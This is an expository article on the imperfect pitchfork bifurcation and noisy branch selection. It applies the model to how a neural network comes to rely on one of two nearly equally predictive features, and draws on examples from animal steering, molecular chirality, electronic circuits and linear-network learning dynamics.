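# The imperfect pitchfork bifurcation as a model of how a neural network chooses between two nearly equal features

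## Two nearly equal features and the pitchfork diagram

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a set of training examples. The examples usually allow more than one way to get the label right. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can use to predict the label. When two features predict it almost equally well, a trained network often relies mainly on one of them, and which one may vary between training runs. The imperfect pitchfork bifurcation, a standard object in the mathematics of dynamical systems, describes a system that must settle into one of two nearly equivalent states while a slight bias favours one of them. It provides a compact model of how the network comes to rely on one feature.

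*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a data set of 224-by-224-pixel images, each showing a circle and a square at random positions. Each shape's colour indicates which of two classes the image belongs to, but is sometimes wrong, and the researchers can set the accuracy of each colour separately. Suppose the shapes are the same size, and the square's colour indicates the correct class in 90% of images and the circle's in 85%. A network could classify by the square, the circle or a mixture of the two, and the question is what determines which it uses.

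A network's choice between the circle and the square can depend on how easily it extracts each feature, as well as on how reliably each predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues call this ease of extraction a feature's availability. When they made the circle larger, ResNet-18 (a common image network with 18 layers) leaned towards the circle even where the square was more reliable. An earlier paper, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), reports the same pattern without images. In a five-layer network, an easy but less reliable feature could suppress a harder, more reliable one. Isolating the effect of a small predictive advantage therefore requires holding ease of learning fixed.

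Paren (2026) provides such a test bed in *Sometimes less is more*. Each feature is a string of bits that signals the answer by whether a hidden half of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. This signal is flipped in a chosen fraction of examples. Longer strings are harder to learn. In the two-feature experiments, one feature has 8 bits and is right 85% of the time, while the other ranges from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% reliability. Some pairs are therefore equally hard to learn and differ only in reliability, at 85% against 80% or 90%, which is very close to the case of interest. Paren reports that both network types he tried learned to use the better feature once the training set reached 80,000 examples. But he averaged accuracy over at least five runs per setting, and an average can't show whether one run in five used the less reliable feature.

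Those runs differ in their *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices of one training run, above all the initial weights. The other quantity needed is the *strength* of a feature, its correlation with the label, written s1 for the better feature and s2 for the worse. If feature and label both take the values +1 and −1 equally often, a feature that is right with probability p has strength 2p − 1, so 90% and 85% become 0.8 and 0.7. The *predictive gap* is δ = s1 − s2 = 0.1, which is about 13% of the common strength s of roughly 0.75. (The colours in the image data vary continuously. Correlating the underlying values with the label gives about 0.79 and 0.72, so the gap depends somewhat on how one codes the feature.)

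The gap is the same in every run, but the random starting weights favour the square in some runs and the circle in others. Hermann and colleagues cite evidence that the starting weights matter. In earlier experiments, networks offered two equally predictive image features tended to favour whichever one a simple linear readout could recover from the untrained network.

### Training as downhill motion

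Gradient descent, the usual training method, measures a network's errors with a single number, the loss, and repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. In the limit of very small steps this becomes a differential equation called *gradient flow*. If w stands for all the weights and L for the loss,

dw/dt = −∇L(w).

A *fixed point* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so the weights stop changing. It is stable if the flow returns there after any small push, and unstable if some small push grows. A *saddle* is a fixed point where the loss falls in some directions but not in others, like a mountain pass.

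Saddles arise naturally when two features are exactly equivalent, meaning that swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. If a network treats the two features identically, the gradient favours neither, so gradient flow keeps the network balanced. But if the loss falls on both sides of this balanced state, even the smallest imbalance grows and the network moves towards one feature.

### The symmetric fork

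The simplest equation with this behaviour has one variable, x. Here x is the *choice variable*: positive when the first feature dominates, negative when the second does, zero when they are equal. The equation is

dx/dt = r x − x³.

Near zero the cubic term is negligible, so a small imbalance changes at rate r, growing if r is positive and shrinking if r is negative. Further out, the cubic term stops the growth. The fixed points satisfy x(r − x²) = 0. For negative r, the only fixed point is x = 0, and it is stable. For positive r, x = 0 is unstable, and there are two stable fixed points at x = +√r and x = −√r. A fixed point is stable if the slope of the right-hand side, r − 3x², is negative there, and unstable if it is positive. The slope is r at the centre and −2r at the two outer points.

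Plotting the fixed points against r gives a single line that splits into three prongs at r = 0, which is how the pitchfork bifurcation got its name. UC San Diego's *Bifurcations*, a chapter of physics lecture notes, associates the shape with systems that look the same after x changes sign. The version here, with the stabilising −x³ term, is called supercritical, while the subcritical version has +x³ and unstable outer states.

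For positive r, the sign of x never changes along a trajectory. A run that starts at x = 0.001 ends at +√r, and one that starts at −0.001 ends at −√r. In a perfectly symmetric system, the sign of the initial x therefore determines the final state, however small that initial value is.

### The tilt, and how the diagram breaks

Suppose now that one side has a slight, constant advantage. A constant term h, the *tilt*, represents it:

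dx/dt = h + r x − x³.

The San Diego notes show that the equation describes downhill motion on the curve V(x) = −h x − ½ r x² + ¼ x⁴. When r is positive and h is zero, the curve has two equally deep valleys. A positive h tilts the curve down to the right, deepening the right-hand valley and making the left-hand one shallower.

*Advanced Differential Equations* (2020), a set of lecture notes, points out that any non-zero perturbation of this kind destroys the pitchfork, a property known as structural instability. For positive h, one unbroken curve of stable states, called the connected branch, runs across the whole diagram. Far to the left it lies just above zero, at about x = h/|r|. It bends upwards as r passes zero, and far to the right it approaches the old upper prong, +√r. The lower prong is now part of a separate curve, the detached branch, which exists only from some positive value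 of r onwards. This branch is a sideways U with its closed end facing left. Its lower arm is stable and approaches −√r, while its upper arm is unstable and approaches zero from below, at about x = −h/r. If h is negative, the whole diagram is flipped upside down.

If r starts negative and rises slowly, the system will follow the connected branch and finish on the favoured side. *Threshold Decision-Making Dynamics Adaptive to Physical Constraints and Changing Environment* (2023) likewise states that, for artificial agents close to the bifurcation point, only one solution is stable and the sign of the bias predicts which one.

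The tilt has the greatest effect at r = 0, where the fork used to be. At r = −1, a tilt of 0.01 moves the resting state to about x = 0.01. At r = 0 the balance is h = x³, so the same tilt moves it to the cube root of 0.01, about 0.215. A 1% advantage therefore has an effect about twenty times its size there.

### Where the disfavoured state disappears

The closed end of the U is a *fold*, also known as a saddle-node bifurcation: a point where a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish together. Its position follows from two conditions. The right-hand side must be zero, because the point is fixed, and its slope must be zero too, because two roots have merged:

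h + r x − x³ = 0 and r − 3x² = 0.

The second condition gives x = ±√(r/3). With positive h the merger happens on the negative side, so x = −√(r/3). Putting this into the first condition gives

h = x³ − r x = √(r/3) · (r − r/3) = 2(r/3)^(3/2),

or, solved for r, r = 3(h/2)^(2/3).

At r = 1 the critical tilt is 2/(3√3), about 0.385. Below that value the system can settle on either feature. With h = 0.1, for example, the stable states are at about 1.05 and −0.95, with an unstable state between them at −0.10. The state for the better feature is slightly further from zero, but a system that reaches the other stable state stays there. Above 0.385 the stable state for the worse feature no longer exists, and every starting point leads to the better one.

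The fold also determines how far apart the two outcomes are when the second one first appears. The three roots of the cubic add up to zero, and at the fold two of them coincide at −(h/2)^(1/3). The third, on the connected branch, is therefore at 2(h/2)^(1/3), so the separation is 3(h/2)^(1/3). *Sensitivity of asymmetric rate-dependent critical systems to initial conditions* (Nené, Rivington and Zaikin, 2018) gives the same formula in a study of how cells commit to one of two fates, where the constant term represents a difference between two incoming signals. The table gives some examples.

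| Tilt h | r at the fold | x of the disfavoured state | x of the favoured state | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.088 | −0.171 | 0.342 | 0.513 |
| 0.05 | 0.256 | −0.292 | 0.585 | 0.877 |
| 0.1 | 0.407 | −0.368 | 0.737 | 1.105 |
| 0.385 | 1.000 | −0.577 | 1.155 | 1.732 |
| 1 | 1.890 | −0.794 | 1.587 | 2.381 |

Even with a tilt of 0.01, the two states are half a unit apart when the second one appears, so they are never close together as they are just past the symmetric fork.

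Very near the fold, the cubic equation behaves like the simpler saddle-node equation, whose only nonlinear term is squared. *Elastic snap-through instabilities are governed by geometric symmetries* (2023) uses this equivalence for bent elastic strips that snap from one shape to another. The equivalence also means that when the tilt is slightly above the critical value, the system moves slowly past the point where the disfavoured state used to be. At r = 1 and h = 0.395, only 0.01 beyond the fold, a system starting well on the wrong side takes about 24 units of time to pass that point, whereas a small imbalance near zero grows by a factor of e in about one unit. If training worked like this, someone who stopped a run early could easily mistake the delay for a final choice.

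The fold condition gives two curves in the (r, h) plane, h = +2(r/3)^(3/2) and h = −2(r/3)^(3/2), which meet at the origin in a sharp point called the *cusp*. Inside the wedge between the curves there are three fixed points, two of them stable, and outside it there is one (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007, *Cusp bifurcation*). Varying r with h fixed at 0 gives the symmetric pitchfork, whose path enters the wedge through the cusp. If h is fixed at any other value, the path crosses one of the curves instead.

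Moving across the wedge in the other direction produces hysteresis, meaning that the system's state depends on its history. If r is held at 1 and h is gradually lowered with x initially positive, x stays positive even after h turns negative. At h = −0.385 the positive state disappears and x drops from 0.58 to −1.15. If h is then raised, x does not become positive again until h reaches +0.385. An advantage that arrives late must therefore be much larger than one present at the start to determine which feature wins.

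### Steering between two targets

Moving animals face this kind of choice. *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives* (Sridhar, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes virtual-reality experiments in which fruit flies and desert locusts faced two identical black pillars. Most first headed for the space between the pillars. As they came closer, the angle between the pillars widened, and at a critical angle (about 110° for flies and 90° for locusts) they turned abruptly towards one pillar, chosen at random. About 30% headed straight for a pillar from the start. The paper's model of the underlying neural activity implies that an animal near the critical angle becomes extremely sensitive to small differences between the options.

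In *From Vision to Decision*, Wang, Sebastián and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a controller for a flying robot and worked out the mathematics for two targets. Their variable x is the difference between the activity devoted to target 1 and that devoted to target 2. The angle between the targets, measured from its critical value, plays the role of r, and the relative difference in their apparent size plays the role of h. When the targets are equal, heading for the middle is always a fixed point, and it loses stability at the critical angle. When they are unequal, the pitchfork becomes disconnected, and the continuous branch leads to the larger target. Their plot of the unequal case uses apparent sizes of 1 and 1.3.

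The example is useful because Wang and colleagues derived these roles from the equations for the whole controller. They reduced the equations to one variable, expanded the result around the critical angle and computed the coefficient of each term. The coefficient of the size difference is positive, so the tilt points towards the larger target.

The sign of the cubic term depends on the gain α, the steepness of the controller's response to input. Combining their formula for the cubic coefficient with their condition for the critical angle shows that the coefficient is negative, as a supercritical fork requires, only for gains below about 3.7. At the gain of 6 used in their diagrams, it is positive and the fork is subcritical. Solving their equation confirms this. At an angle of 120°, about four degrees before the middle course becomes unstable, committed states with about 90% of the activity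 on one target already exist alongside it. So even a model with the right symmetry, one variable and a proper tilt can differ from dx/dt = h + r x − x³ in a way that changes what happens near the critical point.

In a closer comparison to feature choice, the same paper by Wang and colleagues also describes an ordinary neural network trained by reinforcement learning to steer a simulated robot to the nearest of several targets. The network developed a fixed preference for one position in its list of inputs, and the preferred position seemed to depend only on the random initial weights. Further training did not remove the preference, but shuffling the order of the targets during training largely did. This is a single task, and the role of the initial weights is the researchers' conjecture, but a preference that arises this way is the kind of accident that the starting value of x should represent.

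### What x, r and h stand for in a network

For feature choice, x is meant to measure the imbalance between the weights that the whole network gives to the two features. The *instability* r is the rate at which a small imbalance grows. It should be positive only if learning one feature slows the learning of the other, and whether it does depends on the network and the loss. The tilt h is the constant push from the predictive gap. In the image data, it would push towards the square if the shapes were the same size. Enlarging the circle would also change h, perhaps enough to reverse it, so a zero gap means a zero tilt only when everything else about the two features is equal.

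The diagram alone does not establish any of this, and no single published paper appears to derive the whole chain from training data to a tilted pitchfork. In the 1970s, enthusiasts for catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that includes the cusp, applied it to subjects as different as the temper of dogs and social behaviour. Critics objected that many of these applications rested on far-fetched assumptions. A cubic curve with two adjustable constants can be made to resemble many things, so the mapping has to be derived from the equations of the actual system, as Wang and colleagues did for the tilt.

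Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov set out the conditions under which a system with any number of variables reduces to this one-variable form. At the critical point, exactly one direction must be neutral, neither growing nor shrinking to first order, and the cubic coefficient along it must not vanish. The reduction is guaranteed only for small x, in a network near the cusp. It may also produce a squared term, b x², if the two features saturate differently. Shifting x by b/3 removes that term but changes the constants to r + b²/3 and h + r b/3 + 2b³/27. A difference in how the features saturate can therefore act as a tilt even when their strengths are identical. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) uses a similar shift to reach the cusp form in a different machine-learning problem, the moment at which a model that generates data from noise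 commits to one class of output.

The number of features also matters. *Dynamical, value-based decision making among N options* (2020) notes that a well-studied model of value-based choice contains the broken pitchfork for two options, but that this structure does not extend naturally to three. Choosing among more than two features requires more than one choice variable.

The robot's r climbs from negative to positive as it flies towards its targets, so it can follow the connected branch. A network, however, may have a positive r from the first step of training, with x near zero. The outcome then depends on which side of the unstable state, at about −h/r, x starts. With r = 1 and h = 0.1, this state lies at −0.10. A run that starts at −0.05 leans slightly towards the worse feature but still ends with the better one, while a run that starts at −0.2 ends with the worse one. How often training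 ends with the better feature across seeds therefore depends on how widely the starting values of x vary compared with h/r.

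## How a small tilt competes with random fluctuations

### A random start

Suppose that r is fixed and positive and that each run starts at a random value x0 close to zero. Near zero the equation is approximately dx/dt = h + r x, and its solution is

x(t) = −h/r + (x0 + h/r) e^(rt).

The term in brackets keeps its sign as it grows, which confirms −h/r as the boundary between the two outcomes. The *selection probability* P is the fraction of starting values above that boundary. If the starting values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ0, the *initial spread*, then

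P = Φ(h/(r σ0)),

where Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution, is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

With r = 1 and σ0 = 0.1, a tilt of 0.05 puts the boundary half a standard deviation below the average start, and about 69% of runs end on the favoured side. A tilt of 0.2 puts it two standard deviations below, and the share rises to about 98%. The cubic term makes little difference here. It moves the second boundary from −0.200 to −0.209 and raises the probability from 97.7% to 98.2%. For weak tilts, P is roughly ½ + 0.4 h/(r σ0), so a tilt one-tenth of r σ0 adds only four percentage points to an even chance.

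A stronger instability makes the same tilt less effective. The tilt adds to x at a constant rate, whereas the instability multiplies the existing imbalance. An initial imbalance grows by a factor of e in time 1/r, and the tilt contributes about h/r in that time. Doubling r in the first example lowers P from 69% to 60%.

Runs that start near the boundary also take longer to separate. The time for x to reach a size of about 1 is roughly (1/r) ln(1/|x0 + h/r|). With h = 0.05 and r = 1, a run starting at zero takes about 3 time units, and one starting 0.001 from the boundary takes about 7.

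### Noise during the run

Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, so random disturbances continue after the start. The simplest way to represent them is to add white noise ξ(t), a random push that has mean zero and no memory from one moment to the next:

dx/dt = h + r x + ξ(t).

The noise has intensity D, meaning that its accumulated pushes over a time T have variance 2DT. Physicists say that such noise has correlation 2D. The noise is additive, so its strength doesn't depend on x.

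Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, give the equations for the mean m and variance V of a linear system with white noise. Here they become dm/dt = h + r m and dV/dt = 2r V + 2D. With m = 0 and V = σ0² at the start, the solutions are

m = (h/r)(e^(rt) − 1) and V = σ0² e^(2rt) + (D/r)(e^(2rt) − 1).

Since x remains normally distributed, the probability that it is positive is Φ(m/√V). The exponential factors cancel once they are large, which leaves

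P = Φ( (h/r) / √(σ0² + D/r) ).

Continuing noise thus has the same effect as increasing the initial variance from σ0² to σ0² + D/r. The increase is finite even though the noise never stops, because the imbalance eventually grows too large for later fluctuations to reverse. With h = 0.05, r = 1, σ0 = 0.1 and D = 0.005, the noise lowers P from 69% to 66%. If every run started at exactly zero, P would be 76% with the same noise.

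The formula describes which side a run first settles on. Given enough time, noise can push the run back over the barrier between the two valleys. Berglund and Gentz estimate the typical wait as about e^(2H/σ²), where H is the height of the barrier and σ² = 2D. For the untilted curve with r = 1, H is ¼. With σ = 0.1, the wait is about e^50 time units, so long that switching can be ignored. With σ = 0.5, it is about e², or 7 units, so the side a run first settles on is a poor guide to where it will be later.

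The starting spread may itself come from earlier noise. Moss (1988), in *Chaotic and Bifurcating Nonlinear Systems Driven by Noise*, describes an electronic switch that changes abruptly from one stable state to two, with the noise already in the circuit providing the random start. The linear equation gives a simple formula for this situation. Suppose r is held at −r1 until x has settled and then jumps to +r2. Before the jump x has mean h/r1 and variance D/r1, and afterwards the tilt and the noise contribute a further h/r2 and D/r2. The selection probability is

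P = Φ( h √((1/r1 + 1/r2)/D) ).

When r jumps from −1 to +1 with h = 0.05 and D = 0.005, the probability of ending on the side favored by the tilt is Φ(1), or 84%. With the same noise and tilt, it was 76% for runs that started at zero with r already equal to 1. The probability is higher with the jump because the tilt had already moved the average position to +0.05 before r changed.

### Slow passage through zero

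Now let r rise steadily through zero at speed γ, so that r = γt. Multiplying the linear equation by e^(−γt²/2) and integrating from the distant past gives

x(t) e^(−γt²/2) = ∫ e^(−γs²/2) (h + ξ(s)) ds,

where the integral runs up to time t. The starting value has dropped out, because a long stable period erases it. As t grows, the right-hand side approaches a fixed number for each run, and the sign of that number determines the outcome. Its mean is h √(2π/γ). Its variance is 2D times the integral of e^(−γs²), which is σ² √(π/γ) with σ² = 2D. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

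P = Φ( √2 (h/σ)(π/γ)^(1/4) ) = ½[1 + erf( (h/σ)(π/γ)^(1/4) )],

where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. Nené and colleagues trace this formula to work that Dilip Kondepudi and G. W. Nelson published in 1983. The table shows its values for h = 0.05 and σ = 0.1.

| Speed γ | Accumulated tilt | Accumulated noise (standard deviation) | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.075 | 70% |
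| 1 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.396 | 0.237 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1.253 | 0.421 | 99.9% |

Slow passage helps because the tilt always pushes the same way, while the random pushes partly cancel. The factor e^(−γs²/2) is close to 1 only within about 1/√γ time units of the crossing, when r lies between about −√γ and +√γ. Earlier pushes decay because zero is still stable, and later ones matter little because the imbalance is already large. Within this window, the effect of the tilt grows in proportion to the time available, while the effect of the noise grows only as the square root of that time. Slowing the passage by a factor of 100 makes the window ten times longer, so the tilt gains a factor of √10 on the noise. Because this gain grows only as the fourth root of the slowdown, a tilt half as large needs a passage 16 times slower to give the same probability.

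The formula assumes that r starts far below −√γ and finishes far above +√γ. Under that assumption, P tends to 50% as the passage becomes very fast. If r changes over a limited range, however, P can stay above 50% even when the change is abrupt. For example, a jump from −1 to +1 after the system has settled still gives 84%, as calculated above, because the tilt has time to act both before and after the jump.

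At the slow end, x becomes too large for the linear equation. Nené and colleagues point out that at r = 0 the system takes a time of about h^(−2/3) to reach its tilted resting state. If the window is longer than that, x stays close to the connected branch throughout. This happens when γ is below about h^(4/3), which is 0.018 for h = 0.05, so the last row of the table is outside the linear range. The accumulated tilt in that row is 1.25, far above the actual resting position of 0.37.

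The conclusion for that row still holds. When the second stable state appears, at r = 0.256, the favoured state is at 0.585 and the boundary is at −0.29, while noise spreads the runs by only about 0.08 around the favoured state. A rough estimate from the barrier height gives fewer than one wrong choice in 10,000, so the linear estimate of 99.9% correct choices is too low.

### The delay after the critical point

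A system doesn't leave zero the moment zero becomes unstable. Without tilt or noise, a run that starts at r = −1 with a small imbalance x0 follows

x = x0 e^((r² − 1)/(2γ)).

The imbalance shrinks until r = 0 and then grows, but it regains its original size only at r = +1. With γ = 0.01, it shrinks by a factor of e^50, about 10^22, before it starts to recover. Someone who increased r slowly and watched x would conclude that zero was still stable well after it had become unstable.

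Noise shortens this delay sharply. In *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*, Berglund and Gentz (2000) proved results about individual runs in the symmetric case, where h = 0. Until r reaches √γ, the runs stay within a distance of order σ/γ^(1/4) of the noise-free path. They then leave the neighbourhood of zero before r reaches a constant times √(γ |ln σ|), and afterwards stay within about σ/√r of a noise-free path that approaches one of the two stable states. The theorems give explicit, exponentially small bounds on the probability that a run strays from these regions.

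For γ = 0.01 and σ = 0.001, runs are still within about 0.003 of zero when r = 0.1, and they have moved away from zero by the time r reaches a small multiple of 0.26. Without noise, a run that started at r = −1 would stay near zero until r was about +1.

These results require σ to be much smaller than √γ. Berglund and Gentz distinguish two other regimes. If σ is √γ or larger, noise dominates near the critical point and there is no longer a single well-defined moment of departure. If σ is exponentially small, below about e^(−K/γ) for some constant K, the noise-free delay persists and the outcome still depends on the starting value. In the example with r starting at −1 and γ = 0.01, that would require noise of roughly 10^(−22). Any realistic noise therefore removes the influence of the starting value during a slow passage, and each of the two outcomes has a probability close to one half. *Stochastic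 calculus*, an analysis of the same slow passage, likewise finds that the size of the noise controls when the jump happens. It also finds that a run which has reached one branch is unlikely to cross zero again.

The timing also depends on the symmetry assumption. Berglund and Gentz note that the noise-free system behaves very differently if x = 0 is not always a resting state. A tilt creates this situation by moving x away from zero before r changes sign, so departure no longer depends on noise or on a remnant of the starting imbalance.

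When r is fixed at a positive value, zero is unstable from the start, so the system amplifies the starting imbalance and σ0 stays in the formula. When r instead rises slowly from well below zero, σ0 disappears and only the noise near the crossing competes with the tilt. A tilt of 0.05 might therefore win 69% of the time or nearly always, depending on whether r starts positive or rises slowly through zero.

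### Molecular handedness

The best-known use of the swept formula concerns the origin of life. Amino acids and sugars exist in two mirror-image forms, but living things use almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Some model reactions break this symmetry spontaneously, so that one form comes to dominate, and x is the excess of one form over the other. In *Symmetry breaking and pattern selection in far-from-equilibrium systems*, Nicolis and Prigogine (1981) had already described how a weak outside field could let such a system take on the field's asymmetry.

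The weak nuclear force provides a natural tilt because it distinguishes left from right and, through the weak neutral current, very slightly favours one mirror-image form of a molecule. Kondepudi and Nelson (1985) argued in *Weak neutral currents and the origin of biomolecular chirality* that a slow passage through the critical point could make this effect decisive over about 15,000 years, although most researchers had thought it far too small to matter. In *Selection of Molecular Chirality by Extremely Weak Chiral Interactions*, Kondepudi puts the probability that the favoured form comes to dominate at about 98% and says that the mechanism doesn't depend on the details of the reaction.

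In the swept formula, 98% means that the accumulated tilt is about twice the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. That margin is adequate only if the estimates of both are accurate. A tilt ten times weaker would lower the probability to 58%. Restoring it to 98% would require a passage 10,000 times slower, lasting about 150 million years instead of 15,000. Kondepudi cites sceptics, including Keszthelyi and Morozov and colleagues, who held that the asymmetry was too small to have any significant influence. Resolving that disagreement requires the values of h, σ and γ on the early Earth, which the form of the equation doesn't provide.

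Kondepudi and Nelson pointed to calculations by Mason and Tranter, who found that the weak neutral current favours the left-handed amino acids that life uses. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, since chance alone would produce it half the time. With life on Earth as the only observation, a theory that gave the left-handed form a 98% chance would be supported less than twice as strongly as one that gave it 50%.

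Other explanations of handedness require no tilt. Jafarpour, Biancalani and Goldenfeld (2017) analysed a model of self-replicating molecules in which random fluctuations in molecule numbers lead to one dominant form. The mechanism in Chemistry World's *Life's handedness could have arisen spontaneously on Earth* relies instead on how chemical systems adapt to an energy source. Either process could coexist with a small tilt.

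### Electronic circuits

Experimenters can use an electronic circuit to repeat the choice between the two branches as often as they like. Moss explains that researchers build a circuit whose voltage follows the equation they want to study, feed in noise with known statistics, and digitise the output so that they can average over many runs.

*Branch selectivity at a pitchfork bifurcation in the presence of noise* (Hanggi, Moss and McClintock, 1986) describes a circuit that closely matches the swept equation. The control parameter changed linearly with time and took the circuit from one stable state to two. The added noise was Gaussian and white, with a small non-zero mean that served as the tilt. Hanggi and colleagues obtained the probability of each outcome from the measured voltage distributions and compared it with the theory developed for molecular handedness.

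*Branch selectivity at the bifurcation of a bistable system with external noise* (Moss, Kondepudi and McClintock, 1985) and *Observation of symmetry breaking, state selection and sensitivity* (Kondepudi, Moss and McClintock, 1986) both report good agreement with the theory. They also established a universal time scale for such processes. In the linear equation, 1/√γ is a natural candidate for this scale, since measuring time in those units removes the speed from the growth term.

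White noise is an idealisation because real disturbances persist for a while. Kondepudi, Moss and McClintock (1986) therefore tested noise with a finite correlation time in *Branch selection in the presence of coloured noise*, and found that the correlation time had little influence on which branch the circuit took. The derivation suggests that this is because only the total push accumulated within the window around the crossing matters when the correlation time is much shorter than that window.

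The circuits are the most direct physical evidence for the swept formula, though the experimenters built them to obey the tilted equation. Their agreement with the formula supports the approximations used to solve that equation, but it doesn't show that a chemical mixture, a cell or a neural network obeys the equation.

### Simulated gene circuits

Models that were not written as pitchfork equations provide a more independent check. Nené, García-Ojalvo and Zaikin (2012), in *Speed-Dependent Cellular Decision Making in Nonequilibrium Genetic Circuits*, simulated two genes that each activate themselves and suppress the other. Two outside signals move the model cell from an undecided state to one with two stable outcomes. The signals finish at the same strength, but one rises faster, so they bias the cell only while they are changing.

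In sets of 1,000 simulated cells, when the signals were slow, the outcome linked to the faster one was consistently more common. As the signals sped up, the split moved towards 50–50. A larger temporary difference between the signals strengthened the preference and more noise weakened it, in line with the swept formula. Adding more steps between gene and protein reduced the preference only slightly. Nené and Zaikin (2012), in *Interplay between Path and Speed in Decision Making*, extended the idea to networks with many genes and again found that the outcome depends on speed and noise.

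The formula doesn't carry over exactly, because the asymmetry in the two-gene model is temporary, not a constant added to one equation. The temporary asymmetry also explains why the preference can vanish completely at high speed. No bias remains once the signals have levelled off, whereas a constant tilt would keep biasing the outcome after the passage was over.

Nené and colleagues (2018) used the tilted pitchfork as a simple model of such circuits. In one set of simulations, r started in the range with two stable states, moved into the range with one, and then came back. With h = 0.05, σ = 0.1 and a speed of 1, about 80% of runs ended in the favoured state after a long enough excursion, regardless of where they started. The swept formula, which describes this kind of return, predicts 83%. After short or fast excursions, the outcome still depended partly on the starting state, because the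 runs didn't have time to converge before r turned back.

Another of their comparisons is harder to reconcile with the linear theory. They started all runs at x ≈ 0.05 and either swept r upwards from −1 or held it at 1 throughout. They report that the sweep selected the favoured state more often over most noise levels and tilts. For h = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, however, the linear equation gives the favoured state in about 86% of runs with the sweep and 92% with fixed r, because the fixed case amplifies the favourable starting value at once. Strong noise could reverse the order by pushing runs back over the barrier when r stays at 1, but at σ = 0.1 this happens far too rarely to explain the discrepancy. Whether a gradual onset selects the favoured state more often than an immediate one depends on where the runs start, and the simulations don't establish a general advantage for the sweep.

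### Noise that creates or cancels a preference

The selection formulas also depend on the noise being symmetric around its mean. Nené and colleagues tried a heavy-tailed distribution in which large jumps were much more common and always positive. Above a noise level of about 0.08, adding more of this noise moved the share of runs in the positive state towards 100%, whereas adding more Gaussian noise moved it towards 50%. An experimenter who saw only the final proportions could mistake the lopsided jumps for a strong tilt.

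Unequal noise can have a similar effect. In a model of two competing options, Nicolis (2004) gave each option its own equation and its own additive noise. When the noise on one option was stronger, the state dominated by that option became more common, even though nothing else favoured it. Reducing the two variables to a single difference x and adding symmetric noise would hide this bias.

Noise can also remove the preference that a tilt creates. In *Suppression of selection among broken-symmetry states by cross-correlated noises in double-well system*, Gudyma and Maksymov (2009) studied a tilted curve with two valleys in which one noise pushed x directly and another changed the height of the barrier. Both valleys became equally likely despite the tilt when the two noises were correlated to the right degree, but the preference remained when they were uncorrelated. This result describes the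 distribution that a system reaches after a very long time, so it doesn't directly correct the formulas for a first choice. It does mean that a 50–50 split among noisy runs doesn't prove that h is zero.

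## The race between two features in a two-layer linear network

The selection formulas above take the instability, the tilt and the spread of starting values as given. For a neural network, these have to come from the training equations, and the simplest network that allows this is linear. A linear network applies no nonlinear function between its layers, so its output is always a weighted sum of its inputs. Adding a second layer of weights does not let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network trains, because gradient descent then adjusts a product of weights.

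Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the gradient-flow equations for these networks under certain starting conditions. Their basic network has one weight matrix from the inputs to the hidden units and another from the hidden units to the outputs. Training minimises the squared error.

### From correlations to modes

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of *modes*. Each mode pairs one direction in the input with one direction in the output and has a strength s.

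Every mode has a vector of weights leading into the hidden layer and another leading out of it. In the training equations the two vectors of one mode reinforce each other, while vectors of different modes repel. This repulsion makes the general problem hard to solve, so Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that remove it. The two vectors of each mode point in the same direction, at right angles to those of every other mode, and gradient flow keeps them that way. Only their lengths change. Writing a for the length of the incoming vector and b for that of the outgoing one, and choosing the unit of time to absorb the learning rate,

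da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

The product β = ab is the *learned amount*, the weight that the whole network gives to the mode. The weights a and b each change at a rate equal to the remaining error, s − β, times the other weight. Learning is therefore very slow when both are close to zero, even if the error is large.

A single mode can mix several features. With two features and a single label, the correlation matrix is the row (s1, s2), and its only mode mixes the features in the ratio s1 to s2. A fully connected linear network that starts from small weights learns the two features together in that proportion, so there is no race. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) calculates the effect of the first gradient step in very wide linear networks with one output. The step adds a single component, aligned with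 the target, to the pattern of similarities between inputs in each hidden layer.

For a race, each feature needs its own path through the network. The smallest example has the output a1 b1 x1 + a2 b2 x2, where x1 and x2 are the two features. If the features are uncorrelated, have variance 1 and have mean zero, the average loss is

½(s1 − a1 b1)² + ½(s2 − a2 b2)² + a constant.

Neither squared term contains the other feature's weights, so each pair (a, b) obeys the equations above with its own s. A network with two outputs, each predictable from a different feature, would give the same equations.

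The circle and the square from the image data can't satisfy the assumption that the features are uncorrelated. Two uncorrelated features with strengths s1 and s2 together account for a fraction s1² + s2² of the label's variance. This sum can't exceed 1, but the circle and the square have strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, which give 1.13. If the errors in the two colours are independent, the correlation between the colours is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Two uncorrelated features of equal strength can each have a strength of at most about 0.71, so the examples below use strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, which keep the gap at 0.1.

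### The learning curve of one feature

The quantity a² − b² stays constant during training, as one can check by differentiating it. If both weights start small, this constant is small too, so the two weights are nearly equal in size by the time they are large. Setting a = b gives an equation for the learned amount alone,

dβ/dt = 2β(s − β),

whose solution is the S-shaped curve

β(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/β0),

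where β0 is the value at the start. The curve stays close to zero for a long time, rises quickly and levels off at s. Setting β = s/2 gives the half-learning time,

t = (1/2s) ln(s/β0 − 1).

When both features start at β0 = 0.0001, the feature with strength 0.7 is half learned at t = 6.3 and the feature with strength 0.6 at t = 7.2. At t = 6.3, the weaker feature has reached 0.15, a quarter of its final value.

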